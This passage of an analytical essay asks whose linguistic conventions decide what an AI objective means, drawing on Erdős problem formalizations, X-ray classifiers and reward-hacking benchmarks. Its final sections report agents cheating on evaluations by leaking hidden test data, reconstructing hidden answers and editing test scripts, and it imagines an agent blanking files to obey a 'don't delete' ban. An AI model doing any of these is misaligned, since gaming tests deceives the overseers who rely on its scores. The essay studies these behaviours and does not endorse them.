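*Formal Conjectures* describes Lean's acceptance of a proof as "an indisputable ground truth". Even so, people inspect every proof of an open conjecture by hand, in case the statement was misformalized. The library's maintainers also regularly run automated provers on the problems, and when they review the results, they mostly find faulty statements.

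### What makes it Erdős's problem?

Erdős sometimes published the same problem in different words, so the printed text can't settle which problem is his. Problem 75 appeared in three of his papers. Bloom's site had accurately copied the version in one of them, and Aletheia solved that version correctly. The question was not trivial, but experts outside the team pointed out that Erdős had made a mistake in that paper and stated the problem properly in the other two.

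The website's version of Problem 128 had "subgraph" where Erdős's paper had "induced subgraph", and the missing word made the problem trivial. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A subgraph can leave out any of the lines, but an *induced* subgraph has to keep every line between the points it keeps.

Erdős's intention explains what went wrong in these two cases, but we cannot always recover it. Aristotle proved a version of Problem 124 in November 2025. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about the Erdős problems should first confirm that the statement was right. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Aristotle proved the easier one, which appeared in two 1997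 collections that Erdős wrote alone.

Erdős may have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, but he died in 1996 and can't be asked. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős had miswritten the problem but called this "pure speculation". He also saw some weak evidence against it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so perhaps its four authors had missed it.

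Mathematicians also share a sense of which questions are worth asking. This is good evidence of what Erdős meant, since he is unlikely to have knowingly published a question with a one-line answer, but it is not conclusive. His misprint of Problem 75 produced a reasonable question that he did not intend, and he may have meant the easy version of Problem 124.

It would also be unfair to let this sense of interest define the problem, because mathematicians could then dismiss any AI solution by saying that the version it solved had turned out to be dull. In the same discussion of Problem 124, Joseph Myers observed that people can reformulate a problem to keep the intended idea and remove an unexpectedly easy argument. That is a sensible way to write the next problem, but a solution to the original should still count as a solution to the original. Bloom treated Aristotle's proof this way, saying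 that it was a correct proof of something Erdős had asked and that the problem was very easy.

The text of Problem 728 was too vague, and there was too little evidence of what Erdős meant, so the forum had to choose a version. Its members were negotiating what "Problem 728" would refer to, much as Plunkett and Sundell's cooks negotiate what counts as spicy. They chose before the systems attempted the second proof, so it was fair to judge that proof by the chosen version. Barreto had announced the first proof before the choice was made, and it was fair to call that proof a "partial result" because it settled one of the possible versions.

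### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Doctors can treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out through the chest wall and is visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a classifier trained to detect pneumothorax. Most of the X-rays with that label showed a drain, which meant that doctors had already treated those patients. The classifier did far worse on the X-rays without a drain than its overall result suggested. They call this hidden stratification, where good results on a whole class of cases conceal bad results on a group within it.

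Suppose, for example, that 80 out of 100 pneumothorax X-rays show a drain, and a classifier finds 76 of those but only 8 of the other 20. It has found 84 per cent of all the cases but only 40 per cent of the untreated ones.

An engineer who takes the task to be predicting the label will report 84 per cent. Testing on images kept out of training will not reveal the problem, because they come from the same collection, where a drain is a reliable clue. A radiologist who takes the task to be finding patients who need treatment will care about the 40 per cent. On her reading, the classifier fits the literal objective but does not serve its purpose. A doctor gains little from a warning about a lung she has already drained, while an untreated collapse can be an emergency.

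This is a strong case for listening to experts, because seeing which hidden groups matter takes medical knowledge that the labels don't contain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also found uneven performance on another set of medical images, but thought it unlikely to matter clinically because the condition concerned, degenerative disease, is rarely an important or unexpected finding.

However, the engineer and the radiologist agree on what "pneumothorax" means. A lung with a drain in it may still be partly collapsed, and a radiologist would say so in her report. Her authority over the word does not show that the hospital wanted only untreated cases. A hospital might use the same classifier to check whether its drains were working, or to count the previous year's cases, and would then want treated patients included. The radiologist knows why hospitals usually ask for such a system, and this is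 good evidence of what a particular hospital wants unless it tells her otherwise.

A later paper, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), attributed much of the difference in pneumothorax classifiers' performance on men and women to the classifiers' reliance on drains. The share of X-rays showing drains also differed by sex, and when the researchers balanced the images for drains, the performance gap was no longer statistically significant.

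Such hidden groups are still hard to find. The standard audit divides images by recorded details, so it misses any group that the records do not identify (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in newer models that handle both images and text, a good average can hide a collapse in performance on a particular diagnosis.

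That paper also relied on doubtful labels. The labels in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection, came from written radiology reports, and nobody had verified them image by image. Some positive labels belong to X-rays taken after treatment. The researchers therefore repeated their main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. The outlines show where an expert judged the collapsed lung to be, but not whether the patient still needs help.

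### When experts disagree or are scarce

Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought it wasn't rigorous enough because it justified an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems". They debated it but never agreed, so the team published a different answer from a later run.

A defender of experts can reply that this dispute was about how much detail a proof needs, and that nothing in the account suggests the five disagreed about what the problem required. If experts do disagree about that, a judge can call the verdict indeterminate and still rely on them wherever they agree. The team reached a definite grade for 200 of the 212 answers, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often five mathematicians working separately would have agreed.

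Experts are also scarce. Few people can judge a solution to an Erdős problem, and it takes them a long time. Most of the mathematicians who graded Aletheia's answers were not specialists in those problems. They made quick judgments to cut the list to 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists, and Feng and colleagues admit that these judgments may have been less reliable.

One remedy is to have experts check the question instead of every answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this for a benchmark of 68 conjectures from Bloom's site. It took 50 of the statements from the library that *Formal Conjectures* describes and generated the rest automatically, and Bloom checked that each generated statement matched the original problem. An expert who approves a statement before any system has attempted it can't be suspected of choosing a reading to suit the result.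 But experts can miss faults, and some faults in the Erdős problems were noticed only after somebody had found an easy answer.

### Terms that several fields use

In Lean, zero is a natural number, but many number theorists start from one. This difference caused an error in the *Formal Conjectures* library, where one definition required an inequality to hold for every natural number even though it fails at zero. Specialists in Lean and specialists in number theory are each right about how their own field uses "natural number".

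In a case like this, the writer can say which usage she is following. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics also review each contribution to the library. The problem is harder when an objective belongs to two fields at once. A statistician and a physician, for instance, may disagree about what belongs on a list of "significant" differences between two treatments, and deferring to experts does not settle which of them is right. The best reply is that the purpose of the list often will, because a list for prescribing doctors should presumably use the physician's sense.

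### Words without experts

Many objectives include words that nobody has special authority over. Suppose a hospital asks a system to write a comforting letter to a patient about her pneumothorax. A radiologist can say whether the letter describes the condition correctly, but she can't judge any better than the patient's sister whether it is comforting.

Defenders of experts should probably claim authority only over the objective's technical words. A letter that gets the condition wrong would then fail by the radiologist's standard, however kind it is, but she would have no special say over what the other words mean. This claim is much weaker than saying that experts' conventions govern the whole objective, but it is easier to defend.

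It can be unclear whether a word is technical. Feng and colleagues say that only expert mathematicians can accurately judge the mathematical significance of a solved problem, even if others can check that the solution is correct. This is plausible if "significance" means value to further research. But if a company asked an AI system for a significant result because it wanted newspaper coverage, an editor might be a better judge than a mathematician.

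## Should lay users or the wider culture decide?

Nobody is an expert on the word "comforting", so a hospital that wants a comforting letter should probably listen to patients and their families. People use words like this in much of what they ask of AI systems, and the governing community for such objectives might be lay users or the wider culture. Both groups are large, and experiments on how ordinary people understand words give some reason to doubt that either is a single linguistic community.

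### The case for lay users

Most instructions to a deployed chatbot or agent come from people who have never built one. They write "make this shorter" or "find me a quiet hotel" as they would to a friend, and they expect the system to understand the words as a friend would. A company that invites the public to instruct its system in plain English encourages that expectation, so it can't reasonably claim later that its engineers gave "quiet" a special meaning.

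Users also live with the results. Suppose an agent is asked for a quiet hotel and picks the one with the fewest recorded noise complaints, which is a new hotel beside a railway. An engineer reading the log may see nothing wrong, but the guest who lay awake all night knows that the hotel wasn't quiet.

*Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) describes a similar argument in law. Many jurists believe that people are entitled to know what the state commands, which seems to require laws they can read without legal training. The argument doesn't fully apply to AI objectives, because an ordinary person receives the law's commands, whereas a user gives commands to a machine. A weaker point about reliance still applies, since a user who couldn't find out how the engineers defined "quiet" couldn't guard against that definition.

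One can object that a text's readers don't always determine its language. *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024) argues that the nature of a document is better evidence of its language than its audience is. The United States Constitution had at least two audiences. The lay public, who elected its ratifiers, needed only a general understanding, while the officials who enforced it needed precision. Similarly, a customer who tells a bank's agent to "freeze my card" needs only a rough idea of what will happen, and the bank's definition of a freeze can supply the rest. This is a good reason not to interpret every word of an instruction by lay usage, but it applies less to "quiet", which has no official definition.

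If lay users' conventions govern, an individual user can still be wrong about what she asked for. Suppose she says after her trip that by "quiet" she meant "without children". Other users would not have taken the word that way, so the agent did what she asked.

### The case for the wider culture

A request leaves most of its conditions unsaid. Someone who asks an agent for cheap concert tickets doesn't add that the tickets must be genuine, or that the agent mustn't pay with a stranger's credit card. Programmers know such conditions from living among other people, not from programming. Even the unstated rule that an agent asked to make failing tests pass mustn't edit them rests on an idea any schoolchild knows, that you don't pass a test by changing the questions. A defender of the wider culture can therefore argue that every narrower community takes most of its interpretation of a request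 from that culture and adds only the details.

People other than the user may also depend on the words. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to advertise her "spacious" flats, and letting agents conventionally call any flat spacious if it fits a double bed. Tenants will read the advertisement too. If only the trade's usage counted, the trade could keep stretching a word that outsiders rely on.

If the wider culture decides, it is hard to say which culture that is. English speakers in Glasgow, Lagos and Hong Kong share a language but not all of their expectations. A judge might consult a language model as a sample of the culture, but would then have to ask whose writing it was trained on. And a culture's shared expectations come from familiar situations, so they may not cover an action that only an AI agent would take.

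### Counting the concepts behind a common noun

Lay users could still form one community if they all understood ordinary words the same way. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist in a population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half answered questions about animals and half about American politicians. Each participant in the animal group received one target, such as a finch, and repeatedly chose which of two other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. The set had ten animals, so there were 36 possible pairs to compare with each target.

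Participants saw each pair twice, because careless answers could otherwise look like different concepts. They repeated their first answer 88 per cent of the time. By the researchers' measure, two participants picked at random agreed only half the time.

The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the participants into groups that answered alike. The model balanced keeping the number of groups small against predicting the answers accurately, and allowed for the inconsistency that the repeated questions had revealed. With up to 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

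A sample can miss rare groups, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet caught. In its basic form, the estimate is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of groups found among *n* people, *f*₁ is the number of groups with one member, and *f*₂ is the number with two. A lot of one-member groups suggests that there are more to find. For example, if 100 people fall into 8 groups, of which three have one member and two have two, the estimate is about 10. With a refined version of this formula, the researchers estimated that the population has between about 5 and 50 versions of each concept. Their abstract gives the result as "at least ten to thirty" variants for even common nouns, which is more than the sample contained for some of the animals.

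The number of versions is a poor guide to how often two people will differ. If ten versions are equally common, two random people have a 10 per cent chance of sharing one. If 80 per cent of people share a single version and the other nine are equally rare, the chance is 64 per cent. Marti and colleagues estimated this chance at 14 to 70 per cent for the animals and 13 to 33 per cent for the politicians.

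### Overestimating agreement

The participants mostly failed to notice these differences. When they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers, they tended to say about two thirds, whether the true figure was 80 per cent or close to zero. They raised their guesses only for the questions with the most agreement. They expected one another to conform, as people do in a Lewis convention, but often they didn't. This may explain why a group can feel like one community to its members when it isn't.

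Legal training may not stop people from misjudging how clear wording is to others. Waldon, a researcher at Stanford University, describes a 2008 experiment by Solan and colleagues in which people read about an insurance policyholder's loss, decided whether the policy covered it, and estimated how many others would agree. Coverage depended on what counted as "pollution" or "earth movement". Members of the public and American judges both misjudged how clear the wording was. A user's certainty that anybody would have understood her instruction is therefore weak evidence that it was clear.

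### Similarity and application

Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still apply the word to exactly the same birds, so such disagreements don't show that an objective containing the word "penguin" has ten readings. In Putnam's converse example, a speaker has the same concept of elms and beeches, though the two words refer to different trees. Almost everyone would probably count the same number of penguins in a photograph, which is all the agreement an agent needs if it is told to count them.

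The second experiment bears more directly on AI objectives. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered questions about whether each adjective applied, such as "Is a finch smart?" Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but split over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues intended this as another way to measure concepts such as "seal", and found similar numbers of groups, but they acknowledge that participants may have differed over what the adjectives meant.

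Of the two differences, the one over adjectives would be more troubling for someone writing an objective. People are far more likely to argue over a request for an animation of a seal if it asks for a graceful one. The participants all lived in the United States, and the researchers expect that a more varied group might show more diversity.

### A name in two cultures

Philosophers have two main theories of what a name refers to. On the descriptivist view, it refers to whoever best fits the description that speakers associate with it. On the causal-historical view, which Kripke made famous, it refers to the person who first received the name, as long as each later speaker picked it up from an earlier one. That person may not fit the description at all.

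Kripke's test case is a story about the mathematician Kurt Gödel. John has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In the story, a man called Schmidt actually proved it, and Gödel stole his manuscript. A descriptivist will say that when John says "Gödel", he is talking about Schmidt, because Schmidt proved the theorem. Kripke thought it obvious that John is talking about Gödel. The difference could affect an AI objective. If John asks an agent to collect Gödel's letters, the agent should collect the thief's letters on Kripke's reading and Schmidt's on the descriptivist's.

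Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, gave this story to students at Rutgers University in the United States and at the University of Hong Kong. They also used a similar story about a Chinese astronomer, and two stories in which a legend about a real person grows until nothing in it is true of him. They analysed the answers of 31 Western and 41 Chinese students, all of whom read the stories in English.

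On the two stories about a stolen discovery, the Western students gave the causal-historical answer about 57 per cent of the time and the Chinese students about 32 per cent (averages of 1.13 and 0.63 out of 2). The groups did not differ significantly on the two legends. The Chinese students were fluent in English and attended an English-speaking university in Hong Kong, so sharing a language did not guarantee similar answers. Sharing a culture didn't either, since more than four in ten of the Western students' answers about the stolen discoveries were descriptivist.

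### Objections and replications

Machery and colleagues admitted that the two groups might have understood the question differently. Critics pressed this point, because "talking about" can mean whom John has in mind or whom the name itself stands for. *Kripke's Gödel case* identifies another ambiguity, in the description. "The man who proved the theorem" can mean the man who really proved it or the man everyone credits with proving it. A student who takes it the second way will choose the thief, and the experiment will wrongly count her on Kripke's side even though she is going by a description. According to the paper's experiments, this ambiguity changes the proportions but doesn't remove the difference between cultures.

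Other researchers have repeated the study many times. Some of these replications failed, but most researchers now accept that answers to the Gödel story vary both between the two cultures and within them. The difference appears in American and Chinese children by age seven. Ziółkowski, in *The Reference of Proper Names, Semantic Intuitions and Experimental Philosophy*, used further experiments to question the methods.

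*The Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt and Porot, 2018) raises a more basic objection, that experimenters should test how people use names instead of asking for their opinions about reference. It had participants produce their own sentences and found that the results counted "decisively" against classical description theories. This objection matters here because public meaning depends on conventions of use. American and Chinese speakers might use a name the same way and still answer a philosopher's question about it differently. If so, an agent could serve both equally well.

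The 2004 result is more awkward for philosophers whose theories favour a particular community. Putnam, with his elms, and Burge, with his patient, both rely on readers sharing their judgment about an imaginary case. Machery and colleagues left open whether judgments about natural kinds vary as judgments about names do. If they do, the argument for deferring to experts may seem more obvious in some places than in others.

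### When lay people leave a word to lawyers

The case for lay users seems to assume that ordinary people expect everyone to go by ordinary meanings. Many American judges similarly presume that the words in a law have their general, nontechnical meaning because that is how the public will read them. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* reports five studies in which Tobia and colleagues tested this assumption on a total of 4,365 Americans.

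In one part of the first study, people credited legal experts with special knowledge of what legal language means, and in the other they deferred to the experts' interpretations. The second study found that people defer to experts about technical meanings. The third found that people can defer to experts about a word they understand themselves. The fourth tested the judges' presumption of ordinary meaning, and the fifth looked at how ordinary people learn about the law.

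Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both the kind of word and where it appears. A term such as "habeas corpus" has only a legal use, but "intent", "reasonable" and "tribunal" have both an ordinary meaning and a legal one. When terms appear in a law, lay people regularly give them their legal meaning. A judge who wants to be faithful to how ordinary people understand the law therefore can't give every word its ordinary meaning.

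If this holds outside the law, lay users and experts disagree less than they seem to. Suppose lay conventions govern the instruction to count the staff who had flu. If lay people generally defer to physicians on what "flu" means, the lay reading of the instruction is the physicians' reading. The two communities can conflict only over words on which lay people don't defer to experts, such as "comforting", and words that lay people don't realise have a specialist meaning. Lay convention would also set the limits of the experts' authority, which expertise alone does not do.

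This deference may not extend to chat users, because people in these studies relied on the setting to judge whether a term was technical. A law is plainly a legal document, but nothing about a message typed into a chat window shows that "significant" is a statistical term. Even a user who defers to experts may have no view about whether to ask a statistician or a physician.

### No dogs in the restaurant

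A charge of gaming depends on a conflict between letter and purpose, so it matters how ordinary people judge such conflicts. Legal philosophers have argued about them since 1958, when H. L. A. Hart claimed that the text of a rule against vehicles in a park is enough to exclude ordinary cars. Lon Fuller replied by asking whether the rule would also exclude a Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount there as a memorial.

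*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) began with a non-legal rule. After a customer's dog runs around a restaurant and barks, the owner bans dogs so that customers won't suffer such a nuisance again. The researchers recruited 272 volunteers, most without legal training, through social media. Each volunteer considered four of eight incidents and said whether the customer had broken the rule. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the thing in question was a dog and whether it bothered other customers.

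| What the customer brought | Said the rule was broken | Was it a dog? | Did it bother customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a pig costume | 98% | 5.80 | 4.72 |
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Taxidermied dog | 44% | 4.99 | 3.09 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

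Text and purpose both mattered, but text mattered more. When the researchers considered the ratings together, each extra point for being a dog doubled the odds that a participant would say the customer had broken the rule, and each extra point for bothering people raised them by about half.

The robot dog is the closest of these cases to gaming. Participants thought it bothered customers almost as much as the misbehaved dog, but only 27 per cent said that its owner had broken the rule. They gave the quiet dog and the guide dog nearly the same ratings for bothering customers, yet 90 per cent said the quiet dog's owner had broken the rule and only 48 per cent said this of the guide dog's owner. Neither the text nor the stated purpose explains the difference. Presumably many participants were relying on a background belief that a blind customer may bring a guide dog anywhere. The wider culture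 is supposed to complete a rule by supplying such beliefs, but here it left participants almost evenly divided over the guide dog.

In later experiments, Struchiner and colleagues found that people who judged spontaneously were influenced more by how blameworthy the person was, while people in more analytic conditions kept closer to the text. The same lay user might therefore change their verdict after thinking it over.

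### Letter and purpose in fifteen countries

Ivar Hannikainen, who co-wrote the restaurant study, later led a larger project on legal rules. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports experiments with 5,794 participants in total, including a survey in 15 countries. In general, people relied on a rule's letter more than its spirit when they decided which behaviours violated it. But the tendency varied markedly between countries, because people's moral opinion of an act influenced their judgment more in some than in others. Two national groups could therefore agree about what a rule's words mean and still disagree about who had broken it.

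Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to disregard their moral opinion altogether, so they followed the text of a rule more closely. This complicates the idea that deference brings lay people and experts into agreement. If lay people leave a rule to lawyers, they may get a more literal reading than they would have given it themselves.

In another of the experiments, two players who could not communicate adhered more closely to the literal meaning of rules when they had an incentive to coordinate. An example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose each player has a 90 per cent chance of thinking that a rule's words forbid an act, and a 60 per cent chance of thinking the act wrong. Their answers will match 82 per cent of the time if both go by the words (0.9² + 0.1²), but only 52 per cent of the time if both go by their moral views (0.6² + 0.4²). People who disagree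 about morals can still agree on what the text says, and Hannikainen and his colleagues suggest that this is part of textualism's appeal.

Keeping to the letter has other advantages. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* uses a mathematical model to show that cheats can exploit flexible rules by inventing good reasons to break them, so a rigid rule may protect cooperation better when people can't see one another's motives. An Oxford college's sign asking people to keep off the grass "unless you have a good reason" was open to this kind of abuse. In experiments by Katz with 300 lay people and 339 legal practitioners, sympathy for a litigant swayed participants less when they were told to focus on a law's plain meaning than when they were told to consider its makers' intention or public policy. A judge who admires a company might likewise judge its AI model more fairly by keeping to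 the text.

Someone who walks across the college lawn appeals to the rule's purpose to justify breaking its letter. With specification gaming, though, the excuse is usually that the model followed the letter of the objective, even if it defeated the purpose. A community that settles on the literal reading because it is easy to agree on will have trouble answering a company that makes this excuse.

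### From rules to AI objectives

These experiments don't show that the public would think an AI system innocent of gaming. Gaming requires a literal fit, so a person who says that the robot dog's owner kept the rule has accepted half of what would make his behavior gaming. She may also think that he knew what the restaurant wanted. The participants judged whether somebody had broken a rule, so their answers are better evidence of the literal conventions, *L*, than of the community's full reading, *C*.

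A request also differs from a ban. A ban leaves people free to do anything it doesn't mention, so a customer with a cat can fairly point out that the owner banned only dogs. Someone who asks for a quiet hotel wants a result rather than a limit on anyone's freedom, and a friend who booked a hotel by the railway could not defend himself by saying that she never mentioned trains. People may therefore care more about the purpose of a request than the experiments on rules suggest, though this is an untested guess.

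But instructions to AI agents often contain bans, and the findings apply more directly to those. Suppose a user tells an agent not to delete any files, and it overwrites them all with blank pages. As with the robot dog, this follows the letter of the ban but defeats its purpose. If the user's neighbours think as the volunteers did, most will say the agent obeyed, even if they are as angry as she is.

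Sometimes people disagree about the purpose itself. *How to Exercise Integrity in Medical Billing* discusses doctors who press insurance claims as far as the rules allow. It concludes that when sincere people disagree about the spirit of the rules, it is hard to tell gamesmanship from merely creative billing. The public is similarly divided over the blind customer with the guide dog, so a judge can't convict or clear him by appealing to what ordinary people think.

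The wider culture is more useful when nearly everyone agrees. Almost all the volunteers condemned the dog in the pig costume, and hardly any objected to the goldfish. An agent that buys concert tickets with a stranger's card is just as clear a case, and no smaller group's conventions should excuse it. A user who wants a graceful seal would do better to show the agent an example, because neither her fellow users nor the wider culture has a settled view of what is graceful.

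## Whose conventions do reward-hacking benchmarks apply?

In practice, benchmark developers decide what counts as reward hacking, their usual name for specification gaming. They write a definition, then give it to a language model with a record of what an AI agent did and ask whether the agent reward hacked. People check some of the model's verdicts. The conventions are therefore mostly those of AI researchers, although the models used as judges differ in how strictly they apply the same definition.

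### One model, three measurements

METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a horizon of two hours completes about half of the software tasks that take people two hours, and usually does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running.

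METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a behaviour as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

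The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

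Whether a cheating attempt counts as a success or a failure depends on whether the model is scored by the literal test or by METR's reading of the task. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which could underestimate what a model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR did not consider the figures from any of these three methods robust, and relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

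All three estimates use the same list of cheating attempts, so they show only the effect of how METR scored that list. Another group might have drawn up a different list. METR's definition refers to "expected" constraints but doesn't specify who expects them, presumably the people who write and run the tests.

### Acts and outcomes

Benchmark authors disagree about whether reward hacking describes an agent's behaviour or the solution it submits. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the outcome. It gives agents machine-learning tasks with a flaw in the public test data that they could exploit to raise their score, then scores each solution again on hidden data without the flaw. A solution counts as reward hacking if it does well on the public test but fails to track the intended objective, even if the agent reached it by ordinary optimisation with no plan to cheat.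 A run doesn't count if the agent misuses the test data while experimenting but submits a clean solution.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking by what the agent does. Its agents spend hours on engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. A trial counts as reward hacking only if the agent's commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering. The trial counts even if the agent later undid the action or a safeguard blocked it. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the private random numbers used to generate them, and this counted even though the attempt failed.

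The two definitions differ most over solutions that work only on the cases the agent could see. Every model that Cole and colleagues compared did worse on hidden cases than on visible ones, by 18 points on average. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. Cole and colleagues call this the "deployment gap" and treat it mainly as a failure to judge whether work is ready. Prasad and colleagues treat a large gap as the sign of reward hacking. They have some justification, because they planted the flaw and know what a large gap on their tasks usually means. But an aircraft design can fail under new conditions for many reasons other than reward hacking.

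Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, define reward hacking by the designer's intent, but in practice they classify programming runs by what the agent did. Writing the expected answers into a program counts, and so does tampering with the tests. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the testing script. The researchers counted this as reward hacking, though a definition based on outcomes would not have, because the submitted program was correct and passed the original script.

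In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair broken online services, and a language model gives each trial a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more marks a possible attempt at reward hacking, which includes undesirable behaviour such as looking for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more typically means the agent devised a strategy to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair.

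These definitions produce very different totals.

| Benchmark authors | What counts | Share of runs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | A submitted solution that scores well only because of a flaw in the public test | 57.1% |
| Cole and colleagues | A command that shows the agent pursuing the score without doing the work | 1.3% |
| Gabor and colleagues | Writing in test answers or tampering with tests | 0.7% to 2.1% on problems with sound tests, depending on the agent |
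| Fu and colleagues | A suspicion score of at least 0.3 | 15.0% to 68.3%, depending on the judge |

The tasks and agents also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much of the variation comes from the definitions. But a reader who saw only the percentages might think all four groups had counted the same thing.

A blocked attempt is not gaming by the two-index definition, because it never produces a result that fits the text, so "attempted gaming" is more accurate. Someone deciding whether to believe a score needs to know about outcomes. Failed attempts also matter when deciding whether to trust an agent with a real database.

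### Two judges and a coin toss

Prasad and colleagues used two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to judge 1,258 runs by seven agents. The two judges gave the same verdict on 93.6 per cent of them. This figure needs some correction, because two judges will sometimes agree by chance. Researchers commonly use a statistic called Cohen's kappa for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each judge handed out verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On all the runs together, it was 0.872, which is high.

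On one of the three tasks, kappa fell to 0.52. The agents had to predict labels that the researchers had generated by the equivalent of tossing a coin, so an honest method could beat 50 per cent only by luck. The judges still agreed on 86.4 per cent of these runs, but the Claude judge classified only 11.7 per cent of them as reward hacking, and the GPT judge 21.0 per cent. At those rates, they would agree by chance about 72 per cent of the time (0.117 × 0.210 + 0.883 × 0.790), which gives a kappa of about (0.864 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or 0.51. The published figure probably differs slightly because the judges could also answer "unclear", which this calculation ignores.

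According to Prasad and colleagues, the judges disagreed because they applied different noise thresholds. The smallest version of the task shows why a threshold is hard to avoid. Its public test has 20 labels, and random guessing gets at least 13 right about 13 per cent of the time. If an agent tries ten unrelated methods and keeps the best, the chance that at least one reaches 13 rises to about 76 per cent. A score of 65 per cent could therefore come from ordinary trial and error. Convention determines how far above 50 per cent a score must be before it looks manufactured, and the researchers' prompt didn't set a figure.

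The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with 31 human verdicts, deliberately concentrating on difficult cases. After they removed the unclear ones, each judge matched the human verdict in 19 of 25 cases. This error rate does not apply to the judges' work in general, because most cases are easier. But even where the two judges agreed, they matched the human verdict in only 18 of 23 cases.

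### Same order, different thresholds

Fu and colleagues tried four judges with the same procedure. All four scored 2,272 of the 3,000 trials, and at least one declined to score each of the rest. Claude Opus 5 rated 85.0 per cent of these 2,272 trials honest, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra only 31.7 per cent. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.12 to 0.67.

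The judges agreed much more closely on how to rank the trials by suspiciousness. The rankings from Opus 5.5 and Astra had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order, but the two judges put only 51.0 per cent of trials in the same category.

Almost all of this disagreement could come from a difference in strictness. Astra called 31.7 per cent of trials honest and Opus 5.5 called 20.2 per cent suspicious, so the judges could agree on no more than those shares in those two categories. They could not agree on any trial at the most serious level, because Opus 5.5 put none there. They could therefore have agreed on at most 51.9 per cent of trials, and they agreed on 51.0 per cent.

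In this respect the judges are like Oscar and Callie, who agree about how the chili tastes but not about whether to call it spicy. More evidence about the trials would not settle where to draw the line. Fu and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement to the instructions, which included information about the tasks that the judges may have used differently. They say their figures are not evidence that any judge is more accurate. But they had to choose one judge for their main results on reward hacking, and they chose Astra, the strictest.

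This choice does not affect whether an agent passes the benchmark. Fu and colleagues determine that with automatic checks that the service has recovered and that the repair is safe and lasting. A reader can therefore reject Astra's verdicts and still accept the pass rates.

### Borderline cases

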